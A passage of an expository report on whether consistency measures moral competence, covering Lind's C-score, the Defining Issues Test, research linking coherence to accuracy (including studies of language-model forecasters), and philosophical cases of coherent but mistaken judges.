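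The last two rows show the scores for a consistent preference for low-stage arguments. Somebody who thinks that the chance of getting caught is the best reason for or against anything, and that human dignity is the worst, scores 100. So does somebody who barely cares about any argument but slightly prefers the ones about punishment. The calculation squares each distance, as the CWS index does, so the direction of the preference doesn't affect the score, and a person could rank the six stages in any of 720 orders and still score 100.

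Lind intends part of this. He objects to tests that mark people against standards they may not hold, so he uses each person's own moral orientation as the standard. Someone who applies low-stage principles impartially to friend and opponent is morally competent on his definition, but not on the one used here, which requires correct or well-founded verdicts for the relevant reasons. He expects such people to be rare, because he predicts that more competent people will more clearly prefer high-stage arguments. If he is right, a high score would usually indicate good preferences too, but only because of that correlation, which the score doesn't measure.

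### Scores for chance and for partisanship

Lind reports that average C-scores are rarely above 30, and he infers that most people judge arguments mostly or entirely by whether they agree with them. But someone who filled in the test at random would score about 22 on average, rather than 0. The 24 ratings contain 23 independent differences, and the differences between the six stage averages account for 5 of these. The stage of the arguments would therefore account for an average of 5/23 of the variation in random ratings.

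Lind writes that a score above 20 seems to be critical, because experiments have shown some influence of people's inner moral orientations on their behavior only above that score. Someone who answers at random has a good chance of scoring above 20, and about one in 20 such people would score above 43. A consistent partisan scores 0, much lower than random answers usually would. A correction like the one in Cohen's kappa would subtract the 22 points expected by chance and rescale the remaining 78 points to 100. An average of 30 would then become about 10.

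Groups of participants rank the stages in roughly the order that Kohlberg's theory predicts, so average answers are not random. But an individual's score of 25 might come from a person who responds a little to the quality of the arguments and a lot to her own opinion, or from one who was barely paying attention.

A tester could tell the partisan from the inattentive person by giving the test twice and calculating the CWS index for the same 24 arguments. The partisan would have a very high index, because she accepts and rejects the same arguments each time. The inattentive person would have an index near 1. Only someone who responds to moral quality, or the person who prefers low-stage arguments, would have both a high index and a high C-score.

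The partisan can also defend her ratings. Lind asks people how far they accept an argument, not how good they think it is. Suppose our rater thinks the doctor did wrong because nobody may take an innocent life. She may recognize that the opposing argument from the patient's autonomy is serious and still reject it because she thinks autonomy doesn't extend that far. It would be odd for her to accept the best arguments on both sides equally and then say without hesitation that the doctor was wrong, since her verdict would have no connection with her reasons. Accepting the arguments that support one's verdict lowers Lind's score, though it counts as consistency in the test of whether principles match verdicts.

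This defence doesn't cover everything partisans do. Someone who accepts the argument that the workers were unlikely to be caught, but rejects the argument that they were likely to be caught, is treating a poor kind of reason as good when it suits her. Lind is right that this is a fault, and the tests of reframing and repetition would miss it. A fairer test might ask people to rate how relevant each argument is, rather than whether it succeeds.

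### Whether the C-score measures competence

Lind offers four main predictions as tests of validity and says that the data have confirmed all of them almost perfectly:

1. People prefer the six kinds of argument in the order of Kohlberg's stages.
2. Their ratings of neighboring stages have higher correlations with each other than their ratings of distant stages.
3. People with higher C-scores prefer high-stage arguments, and reject low-stage ones, more clearly.
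4. People cannot raise their C-scores when researchers ask them to fake.

He stresses that the prediction about order is risky, since a random order would match it only one time in 720. A match is therefore good evidence that the arguments represent what he meant them to, and the prediction about neighboring stages supports the same conclusion. But both predictions concern people's preferences among stages, and someone could rank the stages in the predicted order while scoring close to zero.

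The success of the third prediction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prediction follows partly from arithmetic. If nearly everyone prefers the stages in the same order, the people whose ratings depend most on stage will usually be those with the clearest preference for high stages. The prediction could still have failed, because a person's partisanship or carelessness might have been unrelated to her preferences.

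Lind contrasts his test with measures of moral orientation, which participants can fake upward on request. People who try to look more moral don't know how to raise a C-score, which counts in his favor. But people who know the formula could learn to rate matching arguments on the two sides alike. Lind seems aware of this danger. He insists that the test is only for research and evaluating teaching methods, and that nobody should use it for high-stakes testing of students, teachers or named institutions. He argues that sanctions make tests less valid and that high-stakes tests stop working within a few years. A company that used C-scores to hire raters would be going against his warning.

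*The Dual Aspect Model of Moral Behavior* (Lind, 2013) reports a correlation of .40 between C-scores and brain activity during a moral decision task, which corresponds to 16 percent of the variation. Lind says that C-scores are also related to helping people in distress, keeping contracts and blowing the whistle. These findings are closer to what one wants from a measure of competence, but they show that high scorers behave better by common standards, which is an external test.

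Biggs and Colesante (2015) examined the test with two American samples totalling 772 people. According to *Moral Competence Test (MCT)*, a guide for ethics teachers that reprints their summary, they applied Lind's criteria and found support for what they call the test's semantic validity. But after they controlled for people's preferences among the stages, those with higher C-scores had less democratic attitudes and were more dogmatic.

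A natural explanation is that once the researchers have accounted for how much people like each kind of argument, the rest of the C-score mainly reflects how uniformly a person applies her preferences, whatever they are. Someone who reacts the same way to every argument of a given type, without considering its content, will do well on this measure, and a dogmatic person might do this. The result doesn't show that high scorers are generally dogmatic, because the C-score and stage preferences are correlated in the general population, and the controls remove what they share.

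In his 2021 article, Lind doesn't mention Biggs and Colesante, and he says that all studies so far have clearly confirmed the test's validity. Following the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, he holds that moral orientations and moral competence are two aspects of the same behavior that can be distinguished but not separated. He could therefore object that removing stage preferences from the C-score leaves something with no psychological meaning. But if he is right, part of the C-score's apparent validity comes from those preferences, and he can't also claim that it measures structure without applying any outside standard. The American finding suggests that consistency in rating arguments is valuable mostly in people who already prefer the better arguments.

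### Giving the score a direction

James Rest, another American psychologist in Kohlberg's tradition, took the opposite approach and scored people on which stages they prefer. His Defining Issues Test presents six dilemmas, each followed by 12 issues that might matter to the decision. Participants rate the importance of each issue and then rank the top four. The traditional P score gives 4 points for ranking a stage 5 or 6 item first, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for fourth, and converts the total to a percentage of the 60 points available. Someone who ranks one such item first in every dilemma, and no others in the top four, earns 24 points, or a P score of 40.

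Rest, Thoma and Edwards (1997) compared ways of scoring the Defining Issues Test and found that Lind's C-score was no improvement on P. The comparison was not entirely fair to Lind, because the test doesn't ask people to rate matching arguments for and against their own opinion, the task his score was designed for. The sequel, *Alchemy and Beyond* (Rest, Thoma and colleagues, 1997), says that a good score should distinguish groups with different levels of education (such as doctoral students in moral philosophy and junior high school students), rise over time and after courses in ethics, and be related to moral comprehension, helpful behavior and civil libertarian attitudes.

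Rest and colleagues credit Lind, however, with noticing in the 1970s that the gap between people's ratings of high-stage and low-stage items widens from high school to college. They found a similar effect in a course for dental students, who came to favor high-stage items and also to reject low-stage ones. They combined the two changes in a new score called N2. It adds to the P score three times

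(average rating of stage 5 and 6 items − average rating of stage 2 and 3 items) / standard deviation of those ratings.

The numerator of this fraction can be positive or negative. In the table of C-scores, the rater who judges by moral quality has a gap of 3 − (−1.5) = 4.5 points and the rater who judges in reverse has a gap of −4.5, although both have a C-score of 100. Consistency still affects the score, because a person who gives very different ratings to items of the same stage has a larger standard deviation and so a fraction closer to zero.

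Rest and colleagues tested N2 on data from well-known earlier studies. In all four studies of ethics teaching, N2 showed the change between the start and end of the course more clearly than P did. For the 502 students combined, the t statistic, which compares the average change with its uncertainty, rose from 11.2 to 13.9. Rest and colleagues conclude that N2 generally outperforms P, and according to *About the DIT*, from the Center for the Study of Ethical Development, N2 has largely replaced P. The improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated. Rest and colleagues had tried dozens of scores on the same data before they found one that clearly beat P, and the study of dental students that led them to the new formula was also one of the four they used to test it.

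A smaller piece of evidence also favors scores with a direction. Faiciuc (2023) compared how the Moral Competence Test and a questionnaire about moral reasons relate to measures of impartial concern for others. A preference for the questionnaire's highest-level arguments was most positively related to these measures. Faiciuc cautions that the result needs to be replicated in larger and more varied samples.

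In these tests, the direction comes from Kohlberg's ranking of the stages. Kohlberg accepted that the ranking needed a philosophical defence of why a higher stage is better, as Lind notes critically. Relying on this ranking makes the P and N2 scores external tests, with an answer key for kinds of reasons instead of verdicts. Such a key may be easier to agree on, since people who disagree about the break-in can still accept that rights matter more than the chance of getting caught.

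This agreement ends at the higher stages. Stage 4 reasons appeal to the existing legal system and established roles, while stage 5 and 6 reasons appeal to fair procedures, basic rights and shared ideals. A thoughtful conservative might believe that respect for existing law should usually decide cases like these, and rank the stage 4 issues first in all six dilemmas, however they were worded and whenever she took the test. If she never put a stage 5 or 6 item in her top four, her P score would be 0. Rest and colleagues count a relationship between scores and civil libertarian attitudes as evidence of validity, so low scores for people like her would tend to make the test look more valid.

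## Whether consistent judges are more accurate where the answers are known

Measuring consistency alone cannot show whether consistent moral judges are right more often, because that would require knowing the correct moral answers. Researchers can test whether consistency predicts accuracy in fields where the answers are known. They can ask people to name the first person to walk on the moon, or to estimate the odds of a poker hand, and then measure how consistent and how accurate each person's answers are. If consistency predicts accuracy there, we can ask why, and whether the same reasons apply to ethics.

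The psychologist Kenneth Hammond argued in 1996 that much research on judgment relies on one of two standards, coherence or correspondence. Judgments have coherence if they follow rules of consistency, such as the rules of probability, and correspondence if they match the facts. A forecaster who gives rain a 70 percent chance and dry weather 30 percent is coherent, even if it rains on only a tenth of such days. Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, reports Hammond's claim that whether people look competent depends on which standard researchers pick.

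A judge can be consistent but very inaccurate, or the reverse. *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, describes someone who sees a 99 percent chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1 percent chance that it does. These beliefs are coherent, but a similar belief in the South African government delayed treatment and led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who puts the chance that HIV causes AIDS at 99.9 percent and the chance that it doesn't at 1 percent is incoherent, because the two add up to more than 100 percent, but is much closer to the truth.

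### Correcting an incoherent judge

When a set of probabilities is incoherent, some adjustment will make it more accurate whatever the facts are. Suppose a student gives a 70 percent chance that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, 20 percent that Buzz Aldrin was, and 60 percent that it was one or the other. The last figure should be the sum of the first two, which is 90. The smallest adjustment that makes the three consistent takes 10 points from each of the first two and adds 10 to the third, giving 60, 10 and 70. The table shows the sum of the squared errors, with probabilities written as decimals.

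| If the first person was | Error of 70, 20, 60 | Error of 60, 10, 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Aldrin | 1.29 | 1.26 |
| Somebody else | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The correction removes 0.03 whoever it was. Mathematicians have proved that this always works for constraints that involve only adding and subtracting.

The same holds for moral judgments if the judge gives degrees of confidence. Suppose our rater is 90 percent sure that Carl's noise is permissible when she reads about people saved, and 50 percent sure when she reads about people killed. Replacing both figures with 70 percent cuts her total squared error from 0.26 to 0.18 if the noise is permissible, and from 1.06 to 0.98 if it is wrong. We can therefore tell that averaging reduces her error without knowing whether the noise is permissible, as long as the two descriptions are equivalent and the question has one right answer.

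The correction makes her more accurate than she was, but it doesn't determine whether she is more accurate than a more consistent judge. A rater who is 10 percent sure both times that the noise is permissible needs no correction, yet if it is permissible, that rater's error is 1.62.

### Giving coherent people more weight

Researchers have tested whether coherent people know more by averaging many people's estimates and giving more weight to the coherent ones. Predd and colleagues (2008) did this with forecasts about sports and the economy and found that the weighted average was more accurate. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) uses data from two earlier projects to try to explain why.

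The first data set came from Karvetski, Olson, Mandel and Twardy, who gave 58 students 60 topics like the moon landing, each with logically related statements to rate. The measure of incoherence is the distance between a person's estimates and the nearest coherent set, which is about 0.17 for the student above. One of the weighting formulas that Collins and colleagues tested, at medium strength, would give her less than a fifth of the weight of a perfectly coherent student. Collins and colleagues corrected everyone's estimates before averaging, so any further gain had to come from the weights.

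Weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4 percent compared with a plain average. That is the best result from many combinations of formula, strength and group size, so anyone choosing a method in advance should expect a smaller reduction.

The weights helped more when the related statements were far apart. Thirty of the students rated one statement from each topic before returning to any topic, while the other 28 rated related statements one after another. People who see "Armstrong" and "Armstrong or Aldrin" in a row can make their numbers fit together without knowing anything about the moon landing. This is hard with dozens of questions in between, but anyone who knows that it was Armstrong will, without trying, answer 100 for "Armstrong", 0 for "Aldrin" and 100 for "Armstrong or Aldrin". Collins and colleagues call this the diagnostic route from coherence to accuracy. Correct answers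 always fit together, so coherence is a sign that someone may know them.

A company choosing judges would want to know whether coherence on some questions predicts accuracy on others. To test this, Collins and colleagues weighted each person's answer on a topic by how coherent that person had been on the other 59 topics. The gain in accuracy was small when related statements were spaced apart and almost vanished when they were grouped together. Coherence on one topic, such as the moon landing, is a sign of knowledge about that topic but a weak sign of general knowledge.

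The other data set gave a different result. In four experiments, 2,858 people read about an island with two species of turtle that look alike but differ in how often they carry certain genes. Participants received some of the probabilities and had to work out the rest. Coherence weighting cut the error by up to 38.0 percent, and coherence on one part of the problem helped predict accuracy on another. This happened because Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, was enough to produce the right answers. Collins and colleagues call this the causal route, because following the rules makes the answers correct.

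Some coherent participants were inaccurate. Four people answered 50 percent to everything, which made their answers perfectly coherent but wrong by about 25 points on average. The strictest weighting formulas weighted these four as if they were experts. Under those formulas, adding people to a large group made the average slightly less accurate, because a larger group was more likely to include one of the four.

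### Economists and poker players

Earlier research by George Wright and colleagues, from 1987 to 1994, found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy. Collins and colleagues reply that those studies were too small, and that the measure of coherence let errors in opposite directions cancel out while the measure of accuracy did not. This reply is weaker against *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2016), which reports interviews with 133 men, nearly all economists, at the American Economic Association's annual meeting.

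An interviewer told economists that among men in their fifties without symptoms, 5 percent test positive on a blood test for prostate cancer and 2.5 percent have the disease. Each economist then estimated the chance that a man with a positive test has cancer, and the chance that a man with cancer tests positive. Out of 1,000 such men, 50 test positive and 25 have cancer. If *x* men are in both groups, the two answers should be *x*/50 and *x*/25, so the first must be half the second, whatever one believes about the test. Twenty-four economists gave answers in exactly this ratio. Thirty-six said that more than half of the men with positive tests have cancer, which is impossible because only 25 of the 50 could.

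Each man guessed an American man's lifetime risk of being diagnosed with prostate cancer and of dying from it. Berg and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing these guesses with published estimates of 17.7 and 2.8 percent. The correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was close to zero (−.042). The 24 perfectly consistent men were typically off by a factor of about 3.5 and the others by a factor of about 2.5, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. The two least accurate men in the sample were both perfectly consistent.

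With about 125 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −.22 to .13, so the data rule out a strong link but not a weak one. The design also gave consistency little chance to improve accuracy. Economists learn Bayes' theorem as students, so many could have worked out the ratio, but knowing the theorem doesn't tell anyone how many men die of prostate cancer. Berg and colleagues deliberately asked about different quantities in the accuracy and consistency questions so that neither measure would depend on the other. Collins and colleagues also found little carry-over between topics. The economists' results show that skill with the rules of probability is a poor guide to knowledge of the facts.

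In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (2022), Zhu, Newall and colleagues asked novices, occasional players and experts to judge poker probabilities, and gave them an equivalent problem about drawing from urns. The more coherent groups were more accurate, and so were the more coherent individuals.

Their explanation is that people estimate a probability by drawing samples in their heads. A card player might imagine dealing five hands and count how many beat hers. If the true chance is 30 percent, her estimate will typically be off by about 20 points with five imagined hands and about 6 points with 50. She makes a fresh set of draws for each question, so with only a few draws her answers to related questions will also be inconsistent. More draws therefore improve both accuracy and coherence. Zhu and colleagues report that the same model reproduces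 the earlier failures to find a link between the two.

The model assumes that the imagined hands resemble real ones. A player who believes that the deck has five aces could imagine a thousand hands, and her answers would be consistent with one another but wrong.

### Whether incoherence costs anything

Researchers can also ask whether inconsistent people do worse in life. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007), in *Individual differences in adult decision-making competence*, gave adults seven tasks, including tests of resistance to framing and of consistency in judging risks. People with better combined scores reported fewer bad experiences that poor decisions can cause, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. But the combined score also covered skills such as applying decision rules, so the result doesn't show whether consistency alone predicts fewer bad experiences.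 The study also relied on people's own reports of those experiences.

Arkes and colleagues doubt that incoherence is costly. The traditional argument that it is costly is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up where she started with less money. Arkes and colleagues found 107 articles on the subject, none of which showed a person being exploited this way. Of 1,036 articles from a search on preference reversals, only four tested whether the reversals cost people anything. In those four, people soon learned to avoid most of the losses. In one, the reversal rate started at 33 percent, halved after three rounds of exploitation and fell below 5 percent after the ninth.

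That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because 1,032 of the articles didn't check whether inconsistent people lost money. The four that did found that people lost money until the losses taught them better. A rater who contradicts herself about Carl loses no money, so she doesn't get that lesson. For that reason alone, inconsistency could last longer in moral judgment than in markets, and it would harm whoever relies on her.

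### Forecasts by language models

Like moral judgments, forecasts about the distant future can't be checked against known answers when they are made. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) therefore tested whether consistency could serve as an early sign of accuracy. They took questions from forecasting sites and news articles, with known outcomes that came after the models' training data ended. From these they built sets of logically related questions, asked each question separately, and measured how far the answers violated ten consistency rules. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, which is 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for one who always answers 50 percent.

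The next table gives the correlation across forecasters between breaking each rule and having a worse Brier score, using one of the paper's two measures of violation. The middle column, added here, shows whether a forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything would satisfy each rule, which follows from the rule itself.

| Rule | Passed by always answering 50%? | Forecasting sites | News questions |
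|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Yes | .67 | −.13 |
| A reworded question gets the same answer | Yes | .61 | .24 |
| If P implies Q, then Q is at least as likely | Yes | .52 | .30 |
| P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | Yes | .25 | .06 |
| "P and Q" lies within the limits set by P and Q | Yes | .72 | .71 |
| "P or Q" lies within the limits set by P and Q | Yes | .24 | −.31 |
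| P equals its average with and without Q, weighted by Q's chance | Yes | .77 | .06 |
| "P or Q" equals P plus "Q without P" | No | .67 | .77 |
| P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | No | .87 | .69 |
| The same for a chain of three events | No | .71 | .69 |
| All ten combined | No | .85 | .66 |

The three rules that a lazy forecaster would break have average correlations of .75 and .72, compared with .54 and .13 for the seven she would satisfy. The other measure of violation shows a similar contrast. Nobody planned this comparison, and the correlations rest on a small set of forecasters, so it is only suggestive. But it fits the results from the spaced questions and the turtles, where coherence was most informative when people couldn't achieve it by accident.

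Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that some of the link exists because stronger models are better in general. For comparison, the models' error rates on a university-level exam correlated with the Brier score at .55 and .38, somewhat lower than the combined consistency figures. Paleka and colleagues also left out forecasters whose Brier score was worse than 0.25, to avoid biasing the results toward their own hypothesis. The correlations therefore describe only forecasters who did at least as well as always answering 50%.

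Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found an even stronger link between consistency and accuracy. They asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's return the next day would fall in various ranges. They then calculated the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against each model's answers, which is zero if the answers are coherent. This profit varied about a hundredfold between models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Ranking the models by profit and by Brier score gave nearly the same order, with a correlation of .91.

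Some of the match between coherence and accuracy is arithmetic, because both measures use the same probabilities and incoherent answers are always further from the truth than their corrected version, as with the student's guesses about the moon. This accounts for at least 0.003 of the least coherent model's Brier score, out of a range of 0.019. The test was also fragile, since details in the prompt that had nothing to do with the forecast could increase incoherence tenfold.

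Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a forecaster more coherent also makes it more accurate. They had a small model answer related questions and adjusted its forecasts to make them consistent. The adjusted forecasts broke the targeted rules less often, but they did not reliably do better on other rules or come closer to what happened. This is compatible with the guaranteed gain described earlier, because the guarantee covers the total error over a set of related questions, and the adjusted forecaster reported only the answer to the original one. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) aims only to impose consistency without making forecasts less accurate.

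Training for accuracy has improved consistency more than training for consistency has improved accuracy. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites research in which rewarding models for accurate forecasts also made them break fewer of Paleka's rules. Forecasters who learn the facts become more coherent because the facts are coherent, but a forecaster can learn to be coherent without learning any facts.

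### When the link should hold for moral judgment

In these fields, consistency was a good guide to accuracy when the judges were better than chance, their errors were mostly random, and they couldn't satisfy the consistency rules by habit.

**Better than chance.** If errors are independent, a judge who is wrong 10 percent of the time contradicts herself as often as one who is wrong 90 percent of the time. So the most consistent judge is the most accurate among judges who are usually right, but the least accurate among those who are usually wrong. Students probably beat chance on the moon landing. Most people are presumably right that it is wrong to torture a child for fun, but a company needs help with moral questions on which people disagree. For example, philosophers split about 60 to 40 over the doctrine of double effect, so if that question has a right answer, their average error rate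 was about 40 or 60 percent. The closer opinion is to an even split, the closer the average judge is to chance, so we can be least sure that judges beat chance on the questions that lack an answer key.

Suppose judges rate how wrong some acts are, and correct ratings exist. A judge's average squared error is *b*² + *s*², where *b* is how far her ratings are off on average (her bias) and *s* is how much they scatter from one occasion to the next. Asking her the same questions again measures only *s*. A judge with no bias and a scatter of 2 points has an average squared error of 4, while a steadier judge with a bias of 3 and a scatter of 1 has one of 10. Consistency therefore picks the better judge only if people differ more in scatter than in bias. This was true of the experienced golfers in Weiss and colleagues' putting task, who all aimed at the same cross.

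Paleka and colleagues mention a case where more consistent models were probably not more accurate. Other researchers had found little or no correlation between accuracy and consistency across reworded questions on TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite popular misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception will repeat it however the question is worded.

An individual's moral judgments vary a lot over time. About one in seven ratings of a dilemma switched sides within a week, and people chose differently between the same two kidney patients on different days. But judges also differ widely in bias. One consistently gives animal suffering no weight, while another consistently gives it as much weight as human suffering. Consistency can probably distinguish careful from careless judges who share an outlook, but it is little help in choosing between outlooks.

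The most common test of moral consistency, rewording a case, can be passed by habit. It resembles the check on reworded forecasts, which was only weakly related to accuracy on the news questions and which anyone can pass by always giving the same answer. A judge who calls everything wrong is like the people who answered 50 percent about every turtle. A tester can make habit less useful by placing the two versions of a case far apart, as with the moon landing, and by including cases that call for different verdicts.

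The better checks on forecasts linked several questions, such as the chance of P, the chance of Q if P happens, and the chance of both. People who disagree about an election still accept the rules of probability that link those questions, whereas moral rules that link different cases are usually part of the dispute. "Letting someone die is as bad as killing them" would make an excellent check, since few people could satisfy it by accident, but many thoughtful people reject it. The main exceptions are the transitivity of "better than", which only a few philosophers deny, and the test of consistent trade-offs, although anyone who always chose to bomb nobody got a perfect score on that test.

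The causal route worked on the turtle problem because the rules of probability were enough to produce the answer. Moral consistency alone almost never settles what to do, so that route is mostly unavailable for moral judgments, except where a judge has to apply principles that someone else has fixed, such as a hospital's written policy. The diagnostic route needs people whose verdicts fit together because they know the answer. If some people do have moral knowledge, their verdicts should be coherent without effort, even on cases placed far apart. But the verdicts of people who are certain and mistaken should be effortlessly coherent too, like those of a student who is sure that it was Aldrin.

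## Judges who are coherent and mistaken

Judges who are certain and mistaken give rise to the main objection to treating consistency as a sign of moral competence:

1. A consistency test compares a judge's answers only with one another.
2. Someone with abhorrent moral views could give answers that fit together perfectly.
3. Someone with abhorrent moral views is not a competent moral judge.
4. So a judge can pass every consistency test without being competent.

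Philosophers have invented several characters to show that abhorrent views can be coherent. One of these philosophers, Sharon Street, doubts that the characters are mistaken.

### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

In a 1999 discussion of Korsgaard's lectures, the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an "ideally coherent Caligula" who shares the Roman emperor's taste for making people suffer but has no conflicting values. If a tester asks for his principle, he says that the best act is the one that causes the most suffering, and all his verdicts follow from that principle. He ranks options by how much suffering they cause, so his rankings contain no cycles. Rewording a case doesn't change the amount of suffering, so it doesn't change his verdict, and he will give the same answers next month. Because he also gives different verdicts to different cases, his CWS index is infinite.

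Derek Parfit's 1984 example, known as Future Tuesday Indifference, concerns a man's own welfare. The man cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonizing operation on Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. Richard Chappell, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), sets out Street's analysis of a version in which the man's preferences change at midnight. When Tuesday begins, he regrets having scheduled the operation. His earlier selves are then in conflict with his Tuesday self and scheme to make sure that it suffers.

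A tester could expose this man by asking him about the operation on Monday and again on Tuesday. But if his indifference lasts through Tuesday, so that he lies in agony and still doesn't mind, his answers never change. The tester can object that the day of the week is irrelevant, but he will reply that it is the most relevant fact. Uhlmann and colleagues' students couldn't say that about race, because they had ruled it out as a reason. A racist who openly counted race would have contradicted nothing he had said. Reframing tests need a list of irrelevant features, and if the judge rejects the list, the tester has to defend it with moral argument.

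### A rater with one rule

Hardly anyone resembles Caligula, but many people apply one crude rule to everything. Suppose a company hires Victor, who thinks an act is wrong if it is illegal and permissible if it is legal. He knows the law well, so his verdicts always match his principle and never vary with how a question is worded or when he answers it.

Victor's rule works fairly well, because the law forbids theft, assault and fraud. Suppose he judges 100 scenes, each under two descriptions, and his rule gives the right verdict on 80 of them. He makes 40 errors in 200 verdicts and never contradicts himself. Our rater, if she is wrong 10 percent of the time, makes about 20 errors and contradicts herself on about 18 scenes. A company that chose between them by consistency would pick Victor, who is wrong twice as often. His mistakes are also about serious matters. In Virginia in 1850, he would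 have condemned anyone who hid a person escaping from slavery and seen nothing wrong with selling an enslaved person.

Caligula and Victor show that passing the tests doesn't prove competence, but it could still be evidence of it. The strength of that evidence depends on how many incompetent judges pass. Suppose that half of the applicants for a job are competent, and that 90 percent of them pass. If 60 percent of the incompetent ones also pass, passing raises the probability that an applicant is competent only from 50 to 60 percent, while failing lowers it to 20 percent. If only 10 percent of the incompetent ones pass, passing raises it to 90 percent. Judges like Caligula are too rare to affect these figures, but judges like Victor may not be.

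### Reflective equilibrium and its starting points

Philosophers have made the same complaint about reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises her principles and her verdicts on cases until they agree. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that the method only reshuffles moral prejudices. He said that firmly believing something at the start is not evidence that it is true, and that a set of fictions can be coherent. Peter Singer argues that many of our intuitions are leftovers of evolution and religious tradition, so a theory's fit with them is no reason to believe it. Defenders recognize the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reflective equilibrium quotes Catherine Elgin's remark that what we accept is "vulnerable to vagaries of history and personality".

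Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath strengthened this objection in their 2010 paper, *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* They imagine someone whose considered judgments include the view that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. He follows the method of reflective equilibrium flawlessly and still holds this view at the end, yet his conclusion seems unreasonable. If we insist that he should have started with better judgments, we admit that we need something other than the method to tell good starting points from bad ones.

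One reply is that someone who believes in random killing should have considered rival theories and the arguments for them, as the wide version of reflective equilibrium requires. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, finds it plausible that philosophers moved from the narrow to the wide version to avoid the complaint that the method is too conservative. But the believer in random killing can read every rival theory and reject the premises that conflict with his conviction. Millgram concludes that appeals to reflective equilibrium won't do what most moral philosophers expect of them.

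*In defense of reflective equilibrium* (2013) argues that critics who call the method "navel-gazing" misunderstand it. Baumberger and Brun answer more specifically that reflective equilibrium takes more than agreement between a person's commitments and theories. The person must also balance respect for her initial commitments against the goals of inquiry, and enough of her final commitments must have some credibility that doesn't come from coherence. These requirements would probably exclude the random killer. But Baumberger and Brun thereby concede that coherence is not enough, which matters for testing judges because a consistency test cannot detect credibility from other sources.

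### What coherence adds to credibility

Philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief have investigated when coherence makes beliefs more likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, by Erik Olsson, traces the modern debate to C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 described how individually unreliable witnesses can make a story highly probable by independently telling the same one. Lewis thought each witness needs at least a little credibility for this to work, while Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that independence is enough.

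Probability theory favors Lewis, if one accepts the usual definition of independence. Suppose a detective thinks there is a 20 percent chance that John committed a burglary, which is odds of 1 to 4. Two witnesses then name John. For each witness, let *L* be the probability of naming John if he is guilty, divided by the probability of naming him if he is innocent. If the witnesses are independent, then

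odds after both reports = odds before × L₁ × L₂.

| The witnesses | Each names John if he is guilty | Each names John if he is innocent | Chance that he is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat credible and independent | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Somewhat credible, but the second repeats the first | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| Independent, but guessing | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Independent, and more likely to accuse an innocent man | 30% | 60% | 6% |

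All four pairs of witnesses agree completely. When they are guessing, *L* is 1, and multiplying by 1 any number of times doesn't change the odds. Michael Huemer proved this in 1997, and Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. Huemer now thinks the proof misrepresents both independence and BonJour's position, but Olsson replies that his definitions are standard.

Two answers from the same judge can take the place of the two witnesses. If a rater answers "permissible" to both versions of Carl's case, her agreement with herself supports that verdict only if she is more likely to say "permissible" when the act is permissible than when it isn't. A judge like Caligula is less likely to say it when the act is permissible, so his agreement with himself is evidence against the verdict.

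Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that adding a belief can make a set of beliefs more coherent but less likely to be true. Suppose you hear that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety cannot fly, which fit together badly. Then you hear that Tweety is a penguin, which explains why it cannot fly. The three claims are more coherent than the first two but less likely to all be true, because each added claim could be wrong. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first study may have done something similar when they adopted the doctrine of double effect. Suppose one of them is 70 percent confident that both of her verdicts are right, that it is permissible to divert the trolley and wrong to push the man. If she is 80 percent confident in the doctrine, given that both verdicts are right, she should be only 56 percent confident in all three.

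In 2002, Luc Bovens and Olsson found a flaw in this argument. When someone tells you that Tweety is a penguin, you gain a report as well as a claim, and the report also supports the claims that Tweety is a bird and cannot fly. Bovens and Olsson showed that a larger, more coherent set of claims can be more probable once we take all the reports into account. Likewise, the doctrine of double effect could make the philosopher's verdicts more probable if she had reasons to believe it besides the verdicts it explains.

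Later results are harder to avoid. In 2003, Bovens and Stephan Hartmann compared sets of three claims reported by independent, equally credible sources. They showed that the sources' credibility can affect which set is more likely to be true. The table gives an example with numbers invented for this report. Its middle columns show the probability, before any source reports, that a given number of the claims are false.

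| | None false | One false | Two false | All false | All true, if sources affirm truths 10 times as often as falsehoods | All true, if they do so twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 10% | 25% | 5% | 60% | 79% | 32% |
| Set B | 10% | 15% | 65% | 10% | 82% | 29% |

Highly credible sources rarely make two mistakes, so the main danger is that exactly one claim is false, which is more likely in set A. Weaker sources make two mistakes fairly often, which makes set B less probable because exactly two of its claims are likely to be false. A coherence measure that ranks A above B therefore favors the less probable set when the sources are highly credible, and a measure that ranks B above A does so when the sources are weak.

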